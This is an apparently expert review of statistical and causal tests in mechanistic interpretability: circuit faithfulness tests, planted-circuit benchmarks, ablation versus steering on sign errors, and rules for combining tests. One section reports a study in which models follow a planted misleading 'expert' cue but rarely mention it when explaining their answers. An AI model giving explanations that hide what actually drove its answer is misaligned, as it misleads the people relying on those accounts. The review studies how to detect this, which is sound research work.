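$$P\big(\delta(e, C^*) > \delta(e^I, C^I)\big) > q^*, \qquad q^* = 0.9,$$

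meaning that the edge matters more than 90% of the random ones. If the data reject this for any edge, the circuit fails. The significance level is 0.05 for the whole circuit, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges. This correction usually guards against false claims, but here it favours the circuit, because it makes any single edge harder to reject.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two were built with Tracr, which compiles a short program into transformer weights, so their structure is known exactly. One reverses a sequence and the other computes the proportion of a given token in the input. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models: an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, in a two-layer transformer; a circuit for completing Python docstrings in a four-layer transformer; and the Mary-and-John and Greater-Than circuits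 in GPT-2 small.

| Circuit | Equivalence (share of inputs on which the circuit outperforms the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled, reversal | Pass (scores identical) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Compiled, proportion | Pass (scores identical) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (0.03) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (0.10) | Fail (0.01) | Pass, but see below |
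| Mary-and-John | Fail (0.24) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail (0.07) | Fail (0.000) | Fail |

Both compiled circuits pass all three tests. Of the discovered circuits, the induction circuit passes two, the docstring circuit passes one, and the two GPT-2 circuits pass none.

### Two inconsistencies in the published results

A tick in the published table means that the circuit passed the test, so the compiled circuits passed every test and the Mary-and-John circuit failed them all. The caption wrongly defines a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, where the null is that the circuit matches the ideal. The compiled circuits have ticks for independence with p-values of 1.000, which are too high to reject the null, while the Mary-and-John circuit has a cross with a p-value of 0.01. The appendix also counts retaining the null as a pass.

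The paper gives conflicting results for the docstring circuit. The table and main text describe it as minimal. According to the appendix, however, only the induction and compiled circuits pass the minimality test, and fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differ significantly from the random ones. If the appendix is right, the docstring circuit passes none of the three tests.

### Bad circuits, strict criteria or large samples

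The discovered circuits failed nine of their twelve tests, or ten if the appendix's docstring result is correct. An ideal circuit would fail each test at most 5% of the time, so chance can't explain this many failures, and these circuits aren't ideal under the conditions of the experiment. But they failed the tests for different reasons, and not every failure means that a circuit is a poor explanation.

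The equivalence failures mostly reflect a strict criterion. The test counts how often the circuit scores below the model, not by how much. A circuit that scored 0.001 below the model on every input would therefore fail, while one that scored 5 points too high on half the inputs and 5 too low on the other half would pass. The Mary-and-John circuit usually scores a little below the model, as expected given that it kept 87% of the average logit difference in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

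A large sample does not explain this failure either. The circuit outperforms the model on 24% of inputs, so far below the permitted minimum of 40% that about 30 inputs are enough to reject equivalence. Smaller samples carry the opposite risk of a Type II error, the failure to reject a false null hypothesis. With 20 inputs, a circuit whose true rate is 24% would pass 74% of the time, compared with 4% for 100 inputs. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the Type II error of the equivalence and independence tests, although retaining the null is the desired result in both. The same gap exists for minimality, where a circuit also passes unless the null is rejected.

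Sample size could matter much more for the independence test, which will detect even very slight dependence if it has enough inputs. The induction, docstring and Mary-and-John circuits all had an HSIC of 0.001, but induction had a p-value of 0.669 and the other two had 0.01. Induction may have passed because it had less data, although the equal HSIC values don't prove that the circuits are equally good, since values from different tasks aren't directly comparable. Shi and colleagues give a dataset size only for induction, which had 40 sequences, so readers can't check whether the other two had more.

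Independence is also an imperfect test of whether the task depends on the circuit. If the rest of the model got the same high score on every input, its scores would be constant and therefore independent of the full model's. The circuit would pass even though the model didn't need it. Conversely, the rest of the model might be unable to do the task but still score slightly higher on prompts with common names. If the full model did too, the circuit would fail.

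The minimality failures are the best evidence of faults in the circuits themselves. Shi and colleagues removed edges one at a time, starting with the least important. They could remove about half of the edges from the Greater-Than circuit, and about a fifth from the Mary-and-John circuit, without making either less faithful. Both circuits therefore include many edges that the model doesn't need for these tasks.

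Some of that excess may be redundancy that the model really has. In the example of two parallel circuits, removing an edge from $C_1$ changes nothing because $C_2$ still works, so Shi and colleagues' test would label every edge in both circuits unnecessary. Under Wang and colleagues' criterion, the same edges would count as necessary, because the experimenter can remove $C_2$ first. The Mary-and-John circuit includes eight backup heads, and edges to and from those heads are the kind that a one-at-a-time test will label unnecessary. The comparison edges may also be more relevant than the test assumes. If the circuit is incomplete, a random path may restore something it lacks, which makes it harder for the original edges to count as necessary.

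Circuits also fail strict tests in models that ought to be easier to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies transformers whose weights are mostly zero, and reports that its circuits are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing. Barez and colleagues describe this method as replacing activations with those from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, then checking that the behaviour survives. In early experiments, even one of the method's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

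### The same circuits against random ones

Shi and colleagues also ran two "flexible" tests that compare a circuit with random circuits instead of an ideal. Here a circuit passes only if the data reject the null hypothesis. Let $D(C)$ be the average squared difference between the scores of circuit $C$ and the full model. For a random circuit $C^r$, the null hypotheses are

$$\text{sufficiency: } P\big(D(C^*) < D(C^r)\big) \le q^*, \qquad \text{partial necessity: } P\big(D(\overline{C^*}) > D(\overline{C^r})\big) \le q^*.$$

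A circuit is sufficient in this sense if it is closer to the model than at least 90% of random circuits are. It is partially necessary if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit does in at least 90% of cases. Shi and colleagues again set $q^*$ to 0.9 and the significance level to 0.05, and drew 100 random circuits made of paths from input to output.

With these settings, a circuit must beat at least 96 of the 100 random circuits. A circuit that really beats 95% of random circuits would pass only 44% of the time, though one that beats 99% would almost always pass.

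The discovered circuits did much better in these tests:

| Circuit | More faithful than random circuits containing this share of the model | Worse to remove than a random circuit of equal size from the rest of the model | Worse to remove than a random circuit of equal size from the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| Docstring | 30% | Yes | No |
| Mary-and-John | 90% | Yes | Yes |
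| Greater-Than | 90% | Yes | Yes |

The two GPT-2 circuits failed every idealised test, but they are more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. A rule that requires a circuit to pass every test would therefore reject both circuits under the idealised tests and accept both under the flexible ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the discovered circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random subnetworks.

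However, beating a random circuit that has 90% of the edges is easier than it sounds. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit includes each edge independently with probability 0.9, the random circuit will contain all 50 only 0.5% of the time, and missing just one may be enough to make it fail. The result is therefore good evidence that the proposed circuit contains important edges, but weak evidence that it contains all of them.

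In the removal tests, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, but not when they were zeros. This is probably because replacing everything gives the model's normal output on the corrupted prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts, which could push the score further from its original value. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit's quality.

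### How much the compiled circuits prove

Shi and colleagues take the compiled circuits' passes as support for the tests. These circuits are positive controls, since a test that rejected them would be missing real causes. But two circuits provide little evidence about how often the tests miss real causes. If a true circuit had only a 22% chance of passing, two would still both pass about 5% of the time, so the results are compatible with a miss rate as high as 78%.

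The equivalence pass, one of the three, was not a test result. A compiled circuit and its model have identical scores, so neither outperforms the other and $P(\Delta > 0)$ is zero. Taken literally, the equivalence formula would therefore reject a perfect circuit. Shi and colleagues explain that the test can't be applied in this case, and count it as a pass because the circuit is equivalent by design.

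Compiled models are also unusually easy to test. Gupta and colleagues note that most weights and activations in these models are zero. A random path therefore often carries no signal, so any edge that has an effect stands out in the minimality test. In a trained model, irrelevant edges also have small effects.

Experiments on the compiled circuits could also have measured how often the tests accept a false circuit, a Type II error that Shi and colleagues did not study. An experimenter could delete a necessary edge from a compiled circuit, or replace it with a wrong edge, and count how often the altered circuit passes.

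### Training a model around a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues built more realistic test cases by training transformers to implement a chosen circuit. They started with a compiled model and assigned each of its heads and MLP layers to a counterpart in a new transformer. During training, they copied an activation from the compiled model's run on one input into its run on another, made the matching swap in the transformer, and penalised any difference between the two models' outputs.

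This procedure, interchange intervention training, can produce a transformer that responds correctly to every swap even though a head outside the circuit also influences the answer. Gupta and colleagues found that such heads were common. To prevent this, they also swapped the activations of unassigned components and penalised any change in the output. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right output on all the validation data. The full collection, InterpBench, has 86 models, of which 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified Mary-and-John circuit. In the example they show, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained transformer.

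The circuit is known to be correct only under the kind of intervention used in training. Under mean ablation, too, only components in the circuit had an effect, but under zero ablation some components outside it did as well. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely correct, but that it also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable. A battery that includes zero ablation may therefore accept a component outside the stated circuit, and it would be unclear whether the test or the stated circuit was wrong.

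ACDC, an algorithm that searches for a circuit by intervening on edges, had looked about as good as subnetwork probing, which uses gradients, when researchers scored both against circuits found by hand. On InterpBench's 16 main models, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). Shi and colleagues' results suggest one reason why hand-found circuits make a poor standard. If half the edges in such a circuit are dispensable, an algorithm that correctly leaves them out gets a lower score.

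Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, arguing that methods which fail on such small models won't succeed on large ones. But they also found that their training left the models with very small gradients, which may be why some gradient-based methods did badly. A method that fails for this reason could still work on an ordinary model.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained another model of this kind for the Mary-and-John task as part of *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They scored each method's ranking of the edges by AUROC, the probability that a true edge ranks above an irrelevant one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.5.

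| Method | Score on the known circuit |
|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (on activations) | 0.81 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Exact activation patching of each edge | 0.28 |

Exact patching did worse than chance, although the attribution methods only approximate it. Yet on the same task in GPT-2 small, its circuits matched the model's behaviour better than any other method's. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done badly because it is slow and was therefore run on fewer examples. They add that it measures each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing several together. The scores are also uncertain because they come from only one model, as the random ranking's score of 0.44 indicates. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a circuit contains the right edges because it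 reproduces a model's behaviour.

### The miss rate of a whole battery

A ranking score such as AUROC does not give a miss rate, because the miss rate depends on the cut-off for passing. Suppose the AUROC is 0.81, and the scores of true and irrelevant edges are normally distributed with equal spread. A cut-off that passes 5% of irrelevant edges would miss 66% of the true ones, and one that passes 20% would miss 34%. Mueller and colleagues chose their measures to avoid relying on a cut-off, which makes sense for comparing methods but leaves the miss rate of any particular rule unknown.

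*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) makes a minimal edit to a pretrained model so that the misleading interventions are known, then scores methods for detecting them. It covers interventions that succeed for the wrong reason, such as patches that work through a dormant pathway, but not real causes that fail a test.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a clear case of a missed cause but does not report how often causes are missed. In one of its coding tasks, both prompts in a pair contain the same variable name, so patching completely misses the part of the circuit that copies the name to the final position. Mean ablation detects that part because the name varies from pair to pair.

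A limited search found no study that runs ablation, patching and steering on planted causes and counts how often a rule combining the three tests misses them. The joint powers calculated earlier, such as 0.51 for three tests, are therefore still predictions based on assumed values. Measuring the three-test power to within 10 percentage points would take about 96 planted components if their results were independent. InterpBench may well contain that many, but components of the same model would not be fully independent.

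A miss rate measured on the existing InterpBench models would probably be too low for ordinary language models, because InterpBench training excludes hidden backups. If another component compensated for a swapped activation, the output would no longer match the algorithm's, and training would penalise the mismatch. Researchers would have to plant redundancy deliberately to measure the misses it causes, for example by training a model around an OR circuit. Steering tests would also need further work, because the planted circuits specify which heads and MLP layers matter but not which directions within them. Gupta and colleagues leave training at that level to future work.

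## Studies that ran several causal tests on the same model

Researchers cannot count the real causes that a set of tests misses in an ordinary trained model, but they can run the tests on the same components and see how often the results differ. Several recent studies did this. Most did not require a component to pass every test, but they report enough numbers to work out what the conclusion would have been under that rule.

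### Wrong signs in five models

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* studies sign errors, where a model writes a minus instead of a plus (or the reverse) during a long calculation but does the remaining arithmetic correctly. Five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters computed determinants of 4×4 matrices and integrated by parts, producing 3,253 solutions, some correct and some with a sign error. The researchers used 1,000 solutions to choose layers and thresholds, and tested on the other 2,253.

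In each experiment, the researchers replayed a solution up to the token before the sign. They measured the sign's lead, which is the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign. To find where the model chooses the sign, they converted the residual stream at each layer into token scores and looked for the layer with the largest lead. Among determinant errors with a clear lead, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 72% to 97% of cases, depending on the model.

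They then intervened on late layers in three ways:

- For ablation, they removed five MLP layers together and compared the effect with that of 40 random sets of five layers.
- For patching, they took a run with an error and replaced one component's output with its average output over correct runs.
- For steering, they weakened or reversed the push that two MLP layers gave towards a minus sign.

The steering direction $\hat{d}$ is the difference between the model's output vectors for "−" and "+", scaled to length 1. The edit to a layer's output $h$ is

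$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the component of the layer's output along $\hat{d}$. With $\alpha = 3$, the value used for the main results, it reverses that component and doubles its size. Unlike adding a fixed vector, the edit has no effect if the layer's output has no component along $\hat{d}$.

On the held-out determinant errors, the results were:

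| Model | Ablation: average change in the lead | Steering: average change in the lead | Steering: signs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.25 | −7.15 | 71 of 163 (44%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | −2.52 | −8.14 | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | −1.24 | −3.33 | 18 of 66 (27%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.32 | −5.54 | 46 of 80 (58%) |
| Phi-4-14B | −0.19 | −8.04 | 6 of 145 (4%) |

The flip counts include only errors in which the written sign started ahead. For Qwen, they are further limited to wrongly written minus signs. A random direction of matched size flipped 1 of 923 cases across the steering experiment, so general disturbance doesn't explain the flips.

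Ablation beat all 40 random sets only in Llama and Qwen. Steering flipped more than 10% of signs, the study's own ceiling for calling Phi unsteerable, in every model except Phi. A rule that requires both tests to succeed would therefore accept the chosen layers in Llama and Qwen. It would reject them in Gemma and Mistral, where only steering succeeded, and in Phi, where both tests failed.

The study reports that steering succeeded on between 4% and 93% of errors across the ten combinations of model and task, counting only wrongly written minus signs. The highest rate is for Llama on integrals, where steering succeeded on 13 of only 14 errors, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to nearly 100%. The next highest rate is 70%, for Mistral on integrals. The upper end of the range is uncertain, but the lower end is better supported because Phi's rate of about 4% on both tasks is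 based on 190 errors.

### Why Phi-4 fails the steering test

The paper calls Phi the best-localised of the five models and the least steerable. "Localised" here means that the sign's lead peaks late in the network, as it does for 97% of Phi's determinant errors, not that a few layers are responsible. Fifteen of Phi's MLP layers push towards the written sign, and the two that the researchers steered supply only 19% of that push. In the other models, the push is concentrated in a handful of layers. Judged by concentration, Phi would be poorly localised, and its resistance to steering would be less surprising.

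Steering also had a large effect on Phi, reducing the lead by 8.04 logits on average, almost as much as in Qwen. It rarely flipped the sign because Phi's wrong signs started with an average lead of about 19.5 logits. In the data used to choose the layers, Phi's median lead on determinants was 17.8 logits, compared with roughly 5.5 to 7.5 for Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

Phi therefore fails the steering test if passing requires the sign to flip, but passes easily if it requires a specific change in the lead. Recording only "fail" would make Phi's layers look the same as a direction with no effect.

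In a small exploratory test, the researchers tried stronger steering, calculating the strength for each case from its response to weaker steering. This flipped 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integral errors. The researchers attribute this result partly to redundancy among the layers.

The number of layers edited at once also matters. In Qwen, editing any single layer at strengths up to 2 flipped at most 1 of 143 signs, while editing two layers together at strength 3 flipped 11 of 39 wrong minus signs. A researcher who tested each layer only separately, at strengths up to 2, would have rejected both.

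### Patching tests a different claim

In only two models, Llama and Qwen, the researchers copied activity from correct runs into runs with errors. This repaired almost nothing. In Qwen, it flipped between 1 and 3 of 99 signs, depending on the layer. If the rule included this test, no model would have a set of layers that passed.

In Llama, patching layer 79 with the average from all correct runs reduced the lead by 1.81 and flipped 27 of 189 signs. But some of those runs contained the opposite sign, so the patch partly swapped one sign for the other. When the researchers averaged only over correct runs with the same sign as the error, the lead rose by 1.00 and only 8 signs flipped.

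These layers seem to carry which sign to write, but not whether that sign is wrong. Their activity is much the same in a correct run with a minus and a mistaken run with a minus, so copying it between the two changes little. The researchers had predicted this failure before running the test. It is good evidence against the claim that the layers hold something specific to errors, but not against the claim that they write the sign. If tests of both claims were combined under a rule that a component must pass every test, the layers would be rejected for lacking a property that writing the sign doesn't require.

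### What 23 confirmed predictions out of 29 mean

The study's scorecard has six predictions for each of five models. Of the 29 predictions that received a score, 23 (79%) were confirmed. If predictions succeeded or failed independently at this rate, a model would pass all six with probability $0.793^6$, or about 25%, and slightly more than one of the five models would be expected to do so. Two did, Phi and Llama. Under independence, two or more would do so about 39% of the time, so this result is weak evidence about whether the checks are correlated.

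The distribution of the failures across models is more informative. Four of the six were on Gemma, which had only five scored predictions. If the six had been distributed at random, the chance of four or more falling on one model would be about 4%. The paper blames a poor choice of scoring layers, which could make several checks fail together.

However, a confirmed prediction does not always mean that a causal test succeeded. For Phi, the last three predictions were that ablation and steering would do almost nothing, so all six of its predictions were confirmed partly because its causal tests failed. For most models, three predictions involve no intervention and concern where the lead peaks and which layers push towards the sign. Llama's steering prediction was added later, and the paper labels it exploratory.

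The thresholds also differ between models. Mistral's ablation result of −0.317 counts as confirmed because its threshold was −0.30, although the main text calls it near-null. Gemma's result of −1.235 is about four times as large but counts as a near-miss because its threshold was −1.5.

Some predictions combine thresholds for both tasks, and the plans handled partial failures differently. Phi's lead peaked late in 92.2% of integral errors, below the 95% threshold, but its prediction still counted as confirmed under a pooling rule fixed in advance. Mistral reached 55.7% against a threshold of 60% and was recorded as a near-miss. Llama had a separate plan for integrals and met 11 of its 12 thresholds. A rule that required every threshold on both tasks would therefore reject all five models.

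The paper is also inconsistent about which Gemma layers it fixed in advance. The scorecard lists layers 55 and 58, but the steering experiment's description lists 58 and 60. The only prediction confirmed for Gemma was the one about steering, and its 18 flips match the count from layers 58 and 60. Gemma's successes and near-misses may therefore come from different layers.

### Three favourable results without their controls

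Passing several tests is weak evidence if each test is too easy to pass. Eftekharizadeh (2026) examined this problem in *What Would Falsify It?* by studying whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on the information that caused the answer.

The experiment adds a sentence to a multiple-choice question saying that a domain expert chose a particular option, which is always wrong. This cue made three models choose the named option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain that answer, two of the models attributed it to the cue in under 2% of cases and the third did so in 6.4%, which leaves open whether the cue still influenced the explanations.

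Eftekharizadeh gathered three kinds of evidence, each with a control designed for the way it could mislead:

| Evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Favourable result | Control | Result under the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect | Top components recovered 2.42 times as much as random ones | Repeat on separate items, requiring at least 2.0 for this ratio and for the effect relative to its spread | 1.85 and 0.57 |
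| Copying activity from the answering run into the explaining run changes the model's predictions | Effect of 0.194 | Copy from a run whose cue named another option | Effect of 0.189 |
| A direction in the activations predicts which option the cue named | $R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.97 | Fit a direction to scrambled cue labels and compare the effects of editing each | 61% to 76% of the effect, in the model with the largest one |

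The first two rows come from Qwen3-1.7B, which also had an $R^2$ of 0.94. When Eftekharizadeh edited the fitted direction in this model, the effect on the explanation was zero to four decimal places, with an interval from −0.0029 to 0.0030. A rule that required only a favourable result of each kind would have led to the conclusion that the model's explanations use the cue.

Requiring every test to pass is guaranteed to limit false positives only if each test has a controlled false-positive rate, and these tests do not. Component importance, the effect of foreign activity and decodability can all be high even when the cue plays no part in the explanation, so adding a third uncontrolled test to the first two gives little extra protection.

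The two controls failed for different reasons. Copying activity had a clear effect, but the effect hardly depended on which cue the activity came from. The comparison of components was inconclusive because the measurement failed a precision check.

### The scrambled-label direction

The control with scrambled labels caught an error that a more common control would have missed. Eftekharizadeh built the direction under test in several steps:

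1. Run each question with a cue naming option X, then with a cue naming another wrong option X′, and subtract the two activations at the last token of the question prompt, where the model gives its answer.
2. Fit one vector for each option letter, so that the difference between two letters' vectors matches the measured differences as closely as possible.
3. For a new question, subtract the vector for X from the vector for X′ and scale the result to length 1.
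4. Erase the activation's component along this direction, or replace it with the component from the run with X′.

The metric compares how much the edit shifts the model's next-token probabilities with how much changing the cue itself shifts them. A score of 1 means the two shifts are the same size.

For the scrambled control, Eftekharizadeh randomly relabelled the options in every training question, so that the labels no longer corresponded to the cues, and then refitted the vectors using the same procedure. A second control used random directions with the same covariance as the model's activations, so that they resembled typical variation in those activations.

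In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the fitted direction gave a score of 0.0028 (interval 0.0022 to 0.0035), which clearly beat the random direction in all three repetitions. However, the scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so the result failed the test, which required the upper confidence limit on this share to be below 50%. An experimenter who used only the random control would have reported a specific effect.

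The scrambled control may be stricter than it looks, because its direction is still a combination of differences between cued prompts. It probably lies largely in the part of the activation space where cues differ, so some of its effect could be a real effect of cue information. The failure shows that most of the effect does not depend on the right pair of options, but the effect could still depend on cues. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges a related weakness, that scrambling also changes which options are paired.

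A score of 0.0028 is also only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue, so this direction would account for very little of the cue's influence even if the whole effect were specific.

### Checking how much each edit changed

Edits along two directions can differ in size even when the directions are scaled to the same length. If an activation has a component of 10 along one direction and 2 along another, erasing the first changes the activation five times as much as erasing the second. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the size of every edit.

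The audit supports the negative conclusion for the comparison in Llama-3.2-3B. The scrambled direction's edits were 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the real direction's, so greater size does not explain their effect. The random direction's edits were about 1.9 times as large but had less effect.

Eftekharizadeh later ran a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, under the same rules, and it gave the study's only positive result. Replacing the cue component gave a score of 0.00047 (interval 0.00020 to 0.00075) and met the criterion against both controls in all three repetitions. The audit weakens this result because the scrambled direction's edits were only 0.36 to 0.39 times as large as the real direction's, and the random direction's were only about 0.08 times as large.

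This imbalance alone could explain the pass. If an edit's effect is proportional to its size, a scrambled direction that reproduced 19% of the effect with these smaller edits would reproduce about half with edits of equal size, and so would fail.

Eftekharizadeh reported the pass together with the imbalance, and did not rescale the edits, move a threshold or reclassify the result. That is sensible, because a researcher who changes a criterion after an unwelcome pass can also change it after a failure. Requiring comparable edit sizes in the criterion from the start would have been better still, since the paper already treats them as a condition for a causal interpretation.

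The fourth model would have failed a rule requiring every test to pass, even without an audit. Erasing the same direction scored −0.0006, with an interval from −0.0013 to 0.0001, and those edits were similar in size to the controls' edits. On the earlier questions used to fix the design, erasure had scored 0.0018 with an interval that excluded zero, which would have looked like support without the test on separate data.

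The study also has a limitation that its controls don't address. The answer to be explained is always X, so changing the cue from X to X′ also changes whether the expert agrees with that answer. A direction that passed every test could still represent this agreement rather than which option the cue names.

### Scoring removal and recovery together

Other studies require a set of components to pass both removal and recovery tests. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) searched Pythia-410M, a small open language model, for attention heads that respond to how often a symbol occurs. Each prompt contained 200 symbols, of which either 50 or 150 were B and the rest were C. Changing the number of Bs changed the difference between the logits of two answer words by $\Delta$.

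They scored each set of heads in two ways. If the change is $\Delta_{\text{abl}}$ after zero ablation, and patching moves the logit difference by $\Gamma$, the scores are

$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{abl}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}.$$

They patched average activity from high-count prompts into low-count ones and vice versa, then averaged the two recovery scores. A set met their joint threshold if its removal score was at least 0.85 and its average recovery score was at least 0.70. Averaging can hide weak recovery in one direction, since scores of 1.00 and 0.40 average 0.70.

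They selected heads separately for four orderings of the symbols, then kept those heads and tested them on other pairs of counts:

| Order of the symbols | Heads | Original counts: removal / recovery | New counts: removal / recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| All B first | 1 | 0.906 / 0.974 | 0.832 / 0.874 |
| All C first | 12 | 0.655 / 0.759 | 0.612 / 0.689 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 / 0.914 | 0.839 / 0.855 |
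| Random | about 7 | 0.866 / 0.823 | 0.786 / 0.811 |

On the original counts, three of the four sets pass both tests, and the other passes only the recovery test. Other heads may do the same work when the heads in that set are missing, or the search's limit of 12 heads may have been too low.

On the new counts, none of the four sets passes both tests, whereas three did before. The removal scores fell by less than 10% in each case, so the heads kept most of their influence, but the sets lost their passes because the original scores were only slightly above the threshold. The set with one head now misses the removal threshold by 0.018. Some decline was likely anyway, because the search had chosen the heads for high scores on these two tests, and three of the four orderings used the same prompts for selection and evaluation.

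Li and colleagues then kept the heads and prompts fixed and measured the response with 256 different pairs of answer words. Of the 1,024 combinations of ordering and word pair, 6.0% met both thresholds. The thresholds are demanding, so the heads can have an effect even in combinations that fail. For the pair "yes" and "no", the average scores were 0.772 for removal and 0.810 for recovery, so recovery would pass but removal would fail.

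The strongest evidence that heads can fail these tests and still influence the model's behaviour comes from a task in ordinary English. The model read 16 short reports and had to say whether more of them supported one state than another, such as an item being open or closed. Eight heads that the researchers had selected using only symbolic prompts scored 0.428 for removal and 0.463 for recovery, far below both thresholds. A rule requiring heads to pass every test would have rejected them, yet ablating them lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

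### Adding components until both tests pass

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use an all-must-pass rule with two tests, but apply it to a growing set of neurons. They studied how Pythia models learn to choose "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". After ranking the neurons by estimated importance, they looked for the smallest number $k$ whose top $k$ neurons satisfy

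$$\min(\text{necessity}, \text{sufficiency}) \ge 50\%.$$

Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that mean ablation removes. Sufficiency is how far the preference moves towards the other verb when the researchers copy in the neurons' activity from the other sentence.

Under this rule, a failed test makes the set larger instead of producing a rejection. In the one-billion-parameter model, the set contained about 42 neurons after 8,000 training steps, 21 after 18,000 and 41 after 50,000, while the model's accuracy stayed high. These are estimates, because Yao and colleagues tested only set sizes that were powers of two and interpolated between them. Taking the minimum also hides which test determined the size.

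The 50% threshold means different things for the two tests. A necessity of 50% means that ablation removes half of the model's preference for the correct verb. If the model prefers "is" in one sentence as strongly as it prefers "are" in the other, a sufficiency of 50% means that patching removes the whole preference. But a patch that destroyed the information about grammatical number without transferring any would get the same score. A higher sufficiency threshold would require the patched model to prefer the other verb.

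### Whether the tests fail on the same examples

Average scores cannot show whether two tests fail on the same examples. If removal and recovery each succeed on 80% of examples, both could succeed on anywhere from 60% to 80% of them. To find the actual figure, researchers have to record both results for every example and report how often both tests succeed.

An intervention that removes and adds information at once does not show the effect of each change separately. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) tested whether models that process images and text use the concepts that researchers can read from their activations. In one example, a model sees the Canadian flag and has to name the country's capital. One edit deletes the activation's component along directions for Canada and adds a direction for Australia. If the answer changes from Ottawa to Canberra, the concept's representation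 can influence the answer. If the answer stays the same, the result does not show whether the deletion was incomplete or the addition too weak.

Huang and Wang also found that interventions generally worked better when they used many directions for a concept instead of only the one for its name. For Canada, the larger set included a direction for "maple". A test on a single direction may therefore miss a concept that the model uses. But editing more directions usually changes more of the activation, so the comparison needs the same check of edit size as Eftekharizadeh's controls.

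### When neither verdict can be trusted

In studies that report a separate verdict for each test, the tests often disagree. Ablation and steering gave different verdicts on two of the five models with sign errors. Removal and recovery differed for one of the four symbol orderings on the original counts and for three of the four on the new counts. Erasing the cue component and replacing it gave different verdicts in one of four models. These disagreement counts are small and depend on the thresholds. They are not miss rates, because two tests that agree can both be wrong.

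The two tests disagreed on Mistral, and it is hard to tell which is right. Ablation reduced the written sign's lead by only 0.32 logits on average over 142 determinant errors, while steering flipped 58% of the signs it could have flipped. One explanation is that ablation missed a real effect, because large changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out in the average. Ablation reduced the lead by 2.73 logits on average in the 66 errors where the written sign led by at least 2 logits, so the lead must have risen by about 1.8 on average in the other 76.

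Other results from the same model suggest that the steering result was misleading. An edit that only removes a tendency to write minus should leave correct plus signs unchanged. In Llama, none of the 72 correct plus signs on determinants became wrong after the edit. In Mistral, 42 of 53 did, as did 79 of 85 on integrals, so there the edit did more than remove that tendency. The ablation result for large leads is also open to doubt, because only 31% of all the errors showed a larger effect than their random comparison.

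Testing more prompts would make each of these numbers more precise but would not show which explanation is right. To find that out, researchers would need a model in which they already know what the layers do.

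## Other ways to combine the tests

When the tests give conflicting results for a component, as ablation and steering did for Mistral's layers, the researcher can keep the original claim and reject the component, or accept the component and make a weaker claim. Most alternatives to the all-must-pass rule accept more components but support only a weaker claim. They miss fewer real causes, but comparing them requires knowing which claim each one supports.

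### The case for requiring even more

Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argues that a circuit should pass tests of necessity and sufficiency, and that its effects should also hold when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. Without this last requirement, a circuit can pass on English prompts because it responds to a surface cue, such as the language or script, that happens to accompany the right answer.

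The worked example is translation into French, where the model has to choose a grammatical gender for the person mentioned. The researcher writes the same sentence in English, German and Spanish, keeping the person's gender fixed, and treats each language as an environment. Changing "he" to "she" changes the meaning, so it doesn't count as a new environment. If $M$ is the behaviour metric, the proposed circuit has to meet four conditions:

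- **Necessity:** ablating the circuit lowers $M$ by at least $\tau_N$.
- **Sufficiency:** copying in the circuit's activity from a sentence with a different gender moves $M$ in the predicted direction by at least $\tau_S$, and the new activity lies within a distance $\delta$ of the old.
- **Stability:** copying in activity from a sentence with the same meaning in another language changes $M$ by at most $\epsilon$.
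- **No surface cue:** patching a separate circuit that tracks the language changes $M$ by at most $\epsilon$.

The researcher draws interventions at random from a mixture of these four kinds. The score $T$ is the probability that an intervention meets its condition, and $T(e)$ is the same probability within environment $e$. Long accepts the circuit if

$$T \ge \eta \quad \text{and} \quad \min_e T(e) \ge \eta.$$

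The second requirement implies the first, because $T$ is an average of the $T(e)$.

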